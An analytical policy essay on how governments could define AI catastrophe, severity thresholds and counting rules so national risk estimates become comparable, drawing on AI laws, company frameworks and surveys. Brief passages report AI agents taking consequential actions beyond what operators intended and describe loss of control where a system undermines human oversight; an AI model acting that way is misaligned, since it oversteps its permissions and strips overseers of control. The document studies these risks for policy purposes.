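# Defining AI catastrophe and its risk units so that national estimates can be compared

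## What a national estimate of AI catastrophe risk has to state

A national estimate of AI catastrophe risk is a figure, made by or for a government, for how likely AI is to cause a disaster of a given size. Governments already make such estimates for pandemics, floods and water supply failures. Making them for AI is new, and the figures in circulation refer to very different things.

If two states each report a 1% risk of AI catastrophe, that number alone does not show which is in more danger. Suppose State A's figure is the chance that one newly released model leads, within a year, to an event that kills at least 50 people. State B's is the chance that all the advanced models in use, taken together, lead at some point in the next 30 years to an event that kills at least a million. If A's companies release ten such models a year, A should expect one of its events roughly every ten years,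 and B should expect one of its own roughly every 3,000 years. A's events are about 300 times as frequent, but if every event kills only the minimum number, A should expect five deaths a year and B more than 300.

A national estimate of AI catastrophe risk has to state the event it covers and the unit it uses. A catastrophic event here means an outcome that meets a stated definition of catastrophe. The word has no standard size, and definitions now in law and in expert surveys range from about 50 deaths to a million.

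### Frontier AI and the routes to catastrophe

Most such estimates concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take this definition from the UK government and point out that the frontier moves as models improve. A 30-year estimate therefore covers models that nobody has designed yet. It also matters whether the estimate is for the model alone or for the model with its tools and surrounding software. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, choose the whole system because most attempts to model the risk would do the same.

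People can misuse such a system, above all to make biological or chemical weapons or to carry out cyberattacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderately resourced gang that uses AI to collect email addresses at small firms, generate ransomware and write convincing phishing messages. Each step takes less skill and time than before, so attacks can become more frequent and succeed more often. For a biological attack, the steps would be ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies ask separate assessors how much AI adds at each step.

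Loss of control can happen without an attacker. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing decisions that have become too fast or too opaque for them, from active loss of control, in which the system itself undermines human control. In September 2026, the UK's minister for AI told Parliament about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had all reported cases. These incidents make the early steps of this route plausible, but they help little in estimating how likely such an episode is to end in mass deaths.

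The remaining route is failure in a critical system that has come to depend on AI, such as a power grid or a hospital network. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* forecast that physical risks would rise as generative AI spread into infrastructure. For a sense of scale, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises the official scenario for a destructive cyberattack on a water company, in which a large population loses its supply, recovery takes several months, and some people die.

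That scenario also shows how the routes overlap. The taps run dry whether an attacker used AI to break in or an AI controller failed by itself, and an estimator who adds up separate figures for each route can easily count one outage twice. A total can also be too low because it leaves out a route. Jackson and colleagues limit their paper to misuse and parts of loss of control, which is reasonable for a research agenda, but a national total with the same scope would omit accidental infrastructure failures.

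Safety engineers define risk as a combination of the likelihood of harm and its severity. Regulators who set limits on deaths usually specify several pairs of values, for example one likelihood for accidents that kill ten people and a lower one for accidents that kill a thousand. A state that publishes a single percentage needs to state the level of severity it applies to.

### The fields of a complete estimate

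Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on how to define a limit on risk, so they reviewed the rules used in aviation, nuclear power, space launch, shipping, and the transport and storage of hazardous materials. They describe the review as non-systematic. They wanted to help companies and regulators decide how much risk to accept, rather than estimate how much there is. But people can compare an estimate with a limit only if both use the same terms, so the list from the review also works for estimates, with small changes. The list follows, with entries that the two imaginary states might have made.

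| Field | What it settles | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | How much harm makes an event count | 50 deaths | 1 million deaths |
| Harms and people counted | Which kinds of harm, from which routes, to whom | Deaths from misuse, inside A | Deaths from any route, worldwide |
| Attribution rule | How much AI must have contributed | The event would not have happened without the model | AI played a direct part |
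| Exposure unit | What the probability is counted over | One model | All frontier models in use |
| Time horizon | By when the event must happen | One year from release | 30 years |

The severity threshold is the number of deaths or injuries, or the amount of financial loss, at which an event counts as a catastrophe. Many regulators set separate limits on the risk that an individual dies and the risk that a single event kills a group. Only the limit on group deaths resembles a catastrophe estimate. A technology that killed a thousand people a year, one at a time, would never cross a threshold of 50 deaths in one event.

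An estimate can change a great deal depending on how many scenarios it includes. US launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The permitted total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but someone comparing the old figure of 30 with the new figure of 100 would think the rule had become three times as lax. Comparing two national estimates is misleading in the same way if one covers only biological misuse and the other covers every route to catastrophe.

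This field also has to state the territory the estimate covers. US nuclear regulators consider individuals within one mile of a plant for one limit and the population within 50 miles for another. Koessler and colleagues think that the territory may have to be unrestricted for AI, since companies sell their services globally and harm can occur anywhere. That approach suits a company, but a government has to choose between a source-based estimate, which covers the risk from models developed or released in the state wherever the harm falls, and an impact-based estimate, which covers the risk to people in the state wherever the model came from. If an attacker in France uses an American model to kill people in Lyon, the deaths belong in America's source-based figure and in France's impact-based one, so adding the two figures would count those deaths twice.

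An attribution rule is the test for whether an AI system contributed enough to a harm for the harm to count. Under the "but-for" test from law, a harm counts if it would not have occurred without the model. Koessler and colleagues consider this test necessary but too broad, because it includes countless cases where AI contributed only marginally. They give the example of a rule limited to direct effects, which would include harm by malicious users but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

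Where the danger existed before AI, as with cyberattacks, some researchers prefer to count only the increase that AI causes, and to state it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The hard part is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If developers compare each release only with the one before, and each of ten releases adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, the total rises by a full point but no single report shows it. Estimators should also say whether they mean the risk before or after safeguards.

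The exposure unit and the time horizon are easy to confuse. State A estimates risk per model and counts harm within one year, but it could have kept the same unit and counted harm within ten. Other industries choose exposure units that fit their machines, so aviation sets risk limits per flight-hour and nuclear power sets them per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month horizon would fit the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so an attack in year three would fall outside the estimate.

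### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A developer or regulator who had filled in these fields could set a risk threshold, a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

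A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do. A company might decide to add safeguards before it releases any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Capability is easier to test than risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to make nerve agents and how well a country has prepared, so the same model can pose different risks in two countries. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is an even cruder proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act uses a figure of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk, and Koessler and colleagues would use compute only for this kind of initial sorting.

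Koessler and colleagues advise using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rely mainly on it. Starting from risk allows cyber and biological dangers to share a unit, and a company commits itself before it knows its own result. The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. Data on past incidents are scarce, and the other information needed is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a binding limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A government that wants to protect a national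 industry would presumably have the same reason.

At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, experts from aviation, nuclear power and AI disagreed about setting probabilistic limits for frontier AI. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some thought the technology was too new and too general for such limits, and others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss them. The reply has some merit. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, US analysts estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure by breaking it into smaller events and giving each a probability. But they knew a reactor's components and the main ways it could fail, and nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI system.

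Ziosi and colleagues, who reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, report that acceptance criteria in frontier AI are "most often operationalised through capability thresholds". In their view, these thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect the outside conditions that affect how likely it is. They also found little research on risk estimates themselves. One developer's policy, assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is consistent with these findings. It defines severe harm as death or injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to any specific risk. The assessors scored it 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance.

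Jackson and colleagues observe that the EU, California and the signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments all call for risk assessments but leave the method largely undefined. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company may express a risk as a percentage range paired with a sum in euros, or simply as "moderate". A government that tried to estimate a national probability from company documents would therefore find few probabilities to use.

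### What the UK government has published

The United Kingdom is a good place to check for official figures, because its government routinely publishes likelihoods for national emergencies in its National Risk Register, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026*. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* describes likelihood in the register as the percentage chance that a reasonable worst-case scenario occurs at least once in a set period, so each figure refers to a defined event and time horizon.

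Officials have mostly described AI risks without giving probabilities. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, has a chapter on frontier AI that covers job losses, disinformation and lower barriers for attackers, but it gives no likelihood for any of them. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss of control. He gave no figures from it. The House of Lords Library called the likelihood of loss of control uncertain and gave no number. These documents contain no official probability of an AI catastrophe, but they cover only one country, and the department may hold estimates that it has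 not released.

The government's stated reason is that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes traditional probabilistic assessment "less effective". This is persuasive for a slow change such as job displacement, but weaker for a biological attack, which happens on a particular day. The same chapter links frontier AI to biological attacks under the heading of acute risks. If officials include AI's contribution in the likelihood of a biological attack, outsiders cannot separate it.

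Numbers are easier to find outside government. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey published in June 2026, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm over five years. Their examples of such harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which few people would consider equally severe.

### Who would use comparable figures

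Emergency planners have the most immediate use for national estimates of AI catastrophe risk. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) ranks pandemics and water failure among the country's most significant risks based on likelihood and impact together, and AI can be added to that ranking only if its likelihood is expressed in the same form. Planners need an impact-based figure because they have to prepare for harm within the country wherever the model came from. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model needs a source-based figure for that model.

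Legislators want the terms defined before they write limits. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) put "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first among the gaps in UK policy. Insurers would need the estimate to state losses in money. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) argues that the US government should require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

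At Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU declared that they would identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be severe without mitigation. Comparable estimates would let them measure how far apart their thresholds are, but would not make them agree on where to set them. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite from different industries and countries range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels are far stricter than British rules for transporting dangerous substances, and the difference can be calculated because both sets of regulators state the number of deaths and an annual frequency.

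## Setting the death and loss threshold

California, New York and a leading bill in the US House of Representatives all define an AI catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the EU and China give no comparable figure for AI, and frontier AI companies have used figures ranging from 100 deaths to thousands. Anyone making a national estimate has to choose a threshold and decide whether injuries count, which losses count, and how to combine a threshold for deaths with one for financial loss.

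### Definitions in law, bills and company policies

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a likelihood, but the law specifies only the severity because it attaches no probability to the word "material".

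The casualty figure fell from more than 100 people in one California State Assembly committee analysis to more than 50 in a later Assembly analysis. The earlier analysis gives the same $1 billion figure.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, first covered "critical harm", meaning 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". Gluck explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 together with amendments that brought it closer to California's. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repeals the first version and adopts California's definition almost word for word. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* says the amending bill was signed on 27 March 2026.

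The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, uses the same two numbers. An earlier federal draft also largely followed the states' definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

A bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated privately, and that Politico published in October 2026, does the same. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only when a foreseeable and imminent risk involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic (2026) had already recommended California's definition in a June policy framework, but only in a footnote. The main text refers to "significant death, injury, or damage".

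The Senate has moved more slowly. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that three senators were negotiating a bill to let the government block unsafe models, but had published no text by mid-September. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet*: a revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

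The EU's AI Act sets no death threshold for systemic risk. It defines the term as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A separate term, "serious incident", covers the death of one person, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU and American states have still adopted similar procedures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that safety frameworks, transparency, risk assessment and mitigation recur in US and international rules.

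The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, also describes extreme risks such as loss of control without numerical thresholds. State Council rules from 2007 do set thresholds for industrial accidents. An accident reaches the highest grade if it kills at least 30 people, seriously injures at least 100, or causes at least 100 million yuan in direct losses. These rules were written for workplaces, so they are only an analogy, but a useful one because they set separate thresholds for deaths and injuries.

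AI companies have mostly set higher thresholds in their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, both refer to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's framework of August 2025 sets a threshold closer to that of the first RAISE Act, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses capability levels that could lead to severe harm and gives no number of deaths.

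A company can keep such a definition for internal decisions, but California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework that covers how it assesses whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. A developer that plans only for thousands of deaths would leave out most of the range the law covers.

Two definitions in the table, one from the top level of the UK's National Risk Register and one from the expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, come from outside AI law and company policy. The last column divides the money threshold by the casualty threshold.

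| Definition | Status | Casualty test | Money test | Money per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law, 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, first version | Replaced in 2026 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | $10 million |
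| RAISE Act, amended | Law, 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | $20 million |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 text | Same as California | Same as California | $20 million |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft, October 2026 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, if imminent | More than $1 billion in damage, if imminent | $20 million |
| Anthropic's policy framework | Proposal, June 2026 | "Significant" death or injury; recommends California's definition | "Significant" damage; recommends California's definition | $20 million, if California's |
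| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Law | No number | No number | None |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Law | One death or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, no amount | None |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance, 2025 | No number | No number | None |
| China's accident rules, top grade | Regulation, 2007 | 30 deaths or 100 serious injuries | 100 million yuan in direct losses | About $0.5 million per death |
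| OpenAI | Company policy, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Around $100 million |
| xAI | Company policy, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion in damages | $10 million |
| Google DeepMind | Company policy, September 2025 | No number | No number | None |
| UK National Risk Register, top level | Official scale | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | £10 million or more |
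| Expert survey, June 2026 | Survey question | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

### Deaths alone, or deaths and injuries

Counting serious injuries together with deaths reduces the number of deaths needed to reach a threshold, by an amount that depends on the hazard. An event with 5 deaths and 46 serious injuries meets California's definition, which requires more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, but would not meet a rule that required more than 50 deaths. If a nerve agent seriously injures four people for each one it kills, an attack reaches 51 casualties at about the tenth death. An outbreak could meet California's threshold before anyone has died if the virus puts a hundred people in intensive care for each one it kills.

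People often omit the injuries when they repeat the figure. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, describes Anthropic's threshold as "50 or more deaths". An estimator who used that summary would exclude every event like the one with 5 deaths and 46 injuries, and would probably underestimate how often events meet the actual threshold.

A second difficulty is that SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act do not define "serious injury". It could mean a night in hospital or a permanent disability. An illness from a biological weapon presumably counts, but trauma after a kidnapping by voice clone might not. Two countries could copy California's wording and still produce counts that differ severalfold because one interprets "serious" more broadly.

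I expect deaths to work better than serious injuries for comparisons between countries, because most states register deaths but few share a definition of serious injury.

Counting only deaths would miss disasters such as a chemical release that blinded a thousand people and killed nobody. A state can address this by publishing a separate figure for injuries, and defining what counts as one, instead of adding injuries to deaths. It should also specify how long after the event a death still counts, because radiation and some toxins can kill years later.

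### Property damage or total economic loss

The money tests cover different kinds of loss. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", so destroyed data and stolen cryptocurrency would presumably count along with burned buildings. OpenAI's "economic damage" is broader and would naturally include lost business.

Suppose an attack shuts down a country's card payments for three days. The attackers steal $300 million, banks spend $50 million replacing equipment, and shops lose $4 billion in sales. Theft and equipment come to $350 million, well under California's threshold. Adding the lost sales brings the total to $4.35 billion. A lawyer might argue that lost sales are a loss of intangible property, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree. Estimators cannot wait for a ruling, so they should state which losses their figures include.

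Lost sales can also be double counted. If half the customers buy the same goods a week later, the shops' loss for the month is closer to $2 billion. Insurers may care about the larger figure, since they pay claims from individual firms, while a finance ministry would want the net loss to the economy.

The FRONTIER Act excludes "the loss of value of equity" from its definition of property, and Gluck notes the same exclusion in California's law. Without this exclusion, a 1% fall in the shares of a company worth $1 trillion would count as a $10 billion loss, and a false rumour about an AI model could cause a large enough fall to qualify as a catastrophe.

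Inflation will slowly lower the money threshold in real terms. The text in AGORA requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but not the $1 billion threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, taking inflation into account, but it also leaves the $1 billion unchanged. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in 30 years would buy what about $410 million buys today. A 30-year estimate that used the nominal figure would therefore show a rising number of catastrophes even if the real damage from AI stayed the same. Setting the threshold in the prices of a stated year avoids this.

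### The exchange rate between money and deaths

Most of these definitions join the casualty test and the money test with "or", so an event needs to meet only one of them. Dividing the money threshold by the casualty threshold gives an implied exchange rate. California's thresholds of $1 billion and 50 casualties imply $20 million per casualty. The expert survey's thresholds of $100 billion and a million deaths imply $100,000 per death, which is 200 times less.

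These ratios may not reflect anyone's view of what a life is worth. The US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $13.2 million in 2023, which is fairly close to California's ratio, but the legislators may have just chosen two round numbers. When they halved the casualty figure from 100 to 50 and kept the $1 billion, the ratio doubled from $10 million to $20 million, and nothing in the definition suggests they meant to double it.

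The ratio matters because it determines which test an event meets first. Suppose a definition has a casualty threshold N and a money threshold M, and a type of disaster causes L dollars of loss per casualty. Its losses reach M when its casualties reach M/L, so it becomes a catastrophe at N or M/L casualties, whichever is smaller. It meets the money test first if L is greater than M/N, and the casualty test first if L is less than M/N.

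Covid-19 gives a rough value of L for a pandemic. The International Monetary Fund projected in early 2022 that the pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion through 2024, and the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Dividing the loss by the deaths gives about $930,000 per death, although the two figures cover different periods. The other two values in this table are invented, and the table treats all casualties as deaths to keep the comparison simple.

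| Type of event | Loss per death | Deaths at which California's definition applies | Deaths at which the survey's definition applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve-agent attack | $2 million | 50 | 50,000 |
| Pandemic like Covid-19 | $930,000 | 50 | About 108,000 |
| Cyberattack on a power grid | $200 million | 5 | 500 |

An event would almost always pass the survey's $100 billion loss threshold before it caused a million deaths. A pandemic as costly as Covid-19 would pass $100 billion after about 108,000 deaths, and a grid attack would pass it after 500. Experts who read the question literally were therefore giving probabilities mainly for very expensive events. Others may have pictured a million deaths anyway, which would make the experts' answers hard to compare.

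The gap between two definitions also depends on the hazard. California's and the survey's death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000, but their financial thresholds differ by a factor of only 100. The two definitions are therefore much closer for a cyberattack that kills nobody than for a poison that kills many people but causes little financial loss.

Two states that use the same death threshold can still count different events if their loss thresholds differ. Suppose C and D both count any event that kills more than 50 people, but C also counts any that costs more than $1 billion, and D any that costs more than $10 billion. Over the next decade, each state expects 20 cyberattacks that cost between $1 billion and $10 billion and kill very few people, 2 attacks that kill more than 50 people and cost less than $1 billion, and 1 disaster that exceeds every threshold. C reports 23 expected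 catastrophes and D reports 3. Someone who knew only that the death thresholds matched would conclude that C faced nearly eight times as many catastrophes as D, although the two states face identical risks.

Publishing a separate count for each test solves most of this. C would report 3 events that meet the deaths test, 21 that meet the money test and 1 that meets both, which gives the original total of 23 (3 + 21 − 1). D also has 3 events by deaths, so readers could easily see that the two counts match. C needs to publish the overlap too, because a reader who added 3 and 21 would count the largest disaster twice.

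### An absolute number or a share of the population

A thousand deaths is about 15 per million people in the UK and less than 1 per million in China. China's threshold would have to be about 20,000 deaths to be as large relative to its population.

A practical argument for using shares of population and output is that hospitals, emergency crews and mortuaries grow roughly with population, so the same number of casualties can overwhelm one country and be manageable in another. Similarly, a loss of $1 billion is around 0.003% of annual output in the United States and around 3% in Iceland.

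A threshold set as a share of the population can be too low in small countries. In Iceland, which has fewer than 400,000 people, fifteen deaths per million is about 6 deaths, roughly the toll of a bad road accident. But if the threshold is a large absolute number, such as a million domestic deaths, an impact-based estimate for Iceland must be zero however dangerous AI becomes, because Iceland does not have a million people.

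Shares also fit poorly with source-based estimates. If an American model contributes to deaths in Brazil and India, dividing those deaths by the American population produces a number with no clear meaning. The natural denominator would be the world population, but dividing every country's figure by the same number would not change how the countries compare.

Absolute numbers are therefore the better basis for comparison, provided that states also say where the deaths must occur. An engineered virus that killed 40 people in each of 30 countries would kill 1,200 in total, but a country that counted only domestic deaths against a threshold of 50 would exclude it. If each country instead applied the threshold to worldwide deaths and also reported how many of them it expected at home, all 30 estimates would include the event. A planner who needs a figure per million can calculate it from the domestic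 deaths and the population.

### Low thresholds and high thresholds

A low threshold produces estimates that people can check within a few years. If an estimator puts the chance of an event with more than 50 deaths at 20% a year, and the risk stays constant, the chance of ten years without one is about 11%, so a decade with no such event would be a good reason to doubt the estimate. If the estimate is 0.1% a year for an event with a million deaths, the chance of ten years without one is 99%, and a decade with no such event would be almost no evidence of whether the estimate is right.

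Low thresholds also allow earlier action. A government that waits for evidence of million-death events will probably get it too late, whereas an attack with 60 casualties might reveal a weakness in time to fix it. How much a small disaster reveals about larger ones depends on whether they have the same causes. A government would learn much more from a series of AI-assisted poisonings about larger chemical attacks than about a model that escapes human control.

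The main argument for a high threshold is that rare, very large events can account for most expected deaths. Suppose that over a decade AI causes ten events with 60 deaths each, and also brings a 1% chance of one event that kills a million people. The smaller events kill 600 people and the larger one adds 10,000 expected deaths, but it adds only 0.01 to an expected count of 10.01 events with more than 50 deaths. A government that tried to minimise that count would concentrate on the smaller events and could ignore most of the expected deaths. Societies also may not recover from the collapse of a state or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, whereas they can recover from an attack that kills 60 people and already have criminal law, insurance and emergency services to deal with it.

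Under existing laws, governments can collect evidence on small events without calling them catastrophes. SB 53 has a lower category, the "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a frontier model that kills or injures even one person. Developers must report these incidents within 15 days, and California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of them every year from January 2027. The FRONTIER Act also includes loss of control when nobody is hurt. Incident reports like these could provide much of the evidence that a low threshold offers, which weakens the argument for using 50 casualties as the only definition of catastrophe.

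The figure of 50 drew public criticism only after it appeared in Anthropic's draft. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the proposal autocratic because, in their view, it lets technology firms dictate acceptable body counts and monetise human life. Neely replies that a threshold for blocking a release does not declare smaller harms acceptable. This seems right, since murder is a crime even when it has one victim, and a developer can be sued over a single death. But Stanciuc reports that the draft would also bar every agency other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model, so no agency could suspend one over harms below the threshold.

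Neely also objects to the regulated company writing the test, because companies tend to choose standards they can meet. However, California had enacted the same numbers a year earlier, so Anthropic did not invent them for its own bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson describing the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

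Some people think the number is already low. In a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, *Congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, one commentator guesses that the drafters went as low as they thought they could get away with, and is glad to have any threshold at all. Safety advocates who attacked Anthropic's draft mostly preferred the FRONTIER Act, which has the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. According to Stanciuc, their objections to Anthropic's draft were that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The word "imminent" may matter more than the number. A model that could help someone build a weapon over three years might easily pass 50 expected casualties and still not pose an imminent risk.

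The FRONTIER Act gives a reason to estimate more than one level of severity. It treats safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. An official who had only the probability of "more than 50 casualties" could not make that comparison, because the same figure would cover a factory explosion that injures 51 workers and a pandemic that kills 50 million people. Separate probabilities for more than 50, more than 1,000 and more than a million deaths would at least show how much of the risk lies in the largest events.

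## Deciding which harms count toward the event

Two states that use the same thresholds can still disagree about whether a disaster counts. Suppose hackers use a frontier model to attack hospitals in six countries, and ten people die in each. The campaign passes California's threshold of more than 50 casualties if all 60 deaths belong to one event, but not if each attack is counted separately. The result may also depend on how much the model helped, how long after its release the attacks came, where the victims lived, and whether the definition covers hackers who use AI as a tool.

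### One incident or several

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts only casualties "arising from a single incident" and does not define "incident". Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that the law has no provision for adding linked incidents together. If one group attacked hospitals in six countries with one plan and one tool, that would look like a single incident, but a developer could reasonably argue that it was six incidents.

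Some other bills and drafts did not limit the harm to a single incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never became law, counted damage from a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. New York's first RAISE Act counted 100 deaths or serious injuries that a developer's model caused or materially enabled, without requiring them to happen together. New York dropped that approach when it adopted the definition California had enacted. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal draft before the FRONTIER Act also left out the words "single incident".

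But leaving them out would make a definition meant for disasters cover ordinary crime too. A model that contributes to one death a week in unrelated crimes would pass 50 deaths within a year.

Gomez and colleagues propose a rule between these two. They designed a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, in which assessors work through eight criteria in order:

1. AI must have been a causal factor, and assessors record how confident they are of this.
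2. Existing law must not exclude the domain, as it may for military uses.
3. Assessors escalate at once, even if nobody has been hurt, when a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when someone has stolen its weights (the trained parameters needed to run a copy), or when its developer has lost control of it.
4. If the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones inside a set time window, assessors judge the whole cluster together.
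5. Assessors identify the category of harm and check whether it reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale.
6. They ask whether containing the incident requires countries to coordinate.
7. They ask whether permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
8. They check whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that affects other systems or countries.

Gomez and colleagues tried this on ten incidents. Five ended in escalation, two in a lower-level alert, and three in no international response. In one case, thousands of unconnected users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, peaking at about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, too low to escalate, but Gomez and colleagues rated the whole pattern 4 or 5. The incident escalated only because the fourth criterion allowed the researchers to judge the images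 together.

This is decent evidence that judging incidents one at a time misses some harm, but weak evidence that the clustering rule gives consistent answers. Elsewhere in the paper, the deepfakes do not reach level 4 in any single category, because the severity scale lacks good descriptors for distress or loss of dignity. The team also chose and judged the incidents itself, and no result depended on a number of deaths. Still, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already applies a similar rule, requiring financial firms to add together related IT incidents that share a root cause.

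Under the clustering rule, the six hospital attacks would probably count as one incident. Attacks by six unrelated gangs might also count as one if they exploited the same weakness in the model's safeguards, because the framework accepts technical, capability and contextual root causes. If a shared capability is enough to group attacks, almost every attack that relies on a model's hacking skill could count as the same incident.

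Clustering can also reduce the number of catastrophes. Joining six attacks that killed ten people each raises the count from zero to one, but joining six that killed 60 each lowers it from six to one. That drop makes little difference to officials who only need to know whether to respond, but it changes an annual frequency by a factor of six. A workable rule for estimates would be to join attacks only if the same people planned them or the same fault set them off, within a stated period such as a year. Estimators should also publish the number of attacks in each cluster.

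Someone must also notice that the harms are linked before they can be counted as one event. If the hackers used three companies' models, each in two countries, no company would know of more than 20 deaths. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, argue that finding patterns across companies requires shared definitions and agreements to exchange data. Some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists found them. Past counts of linked incidents are therefore probably too low, and estimators who base forecasts on them should allow for that.

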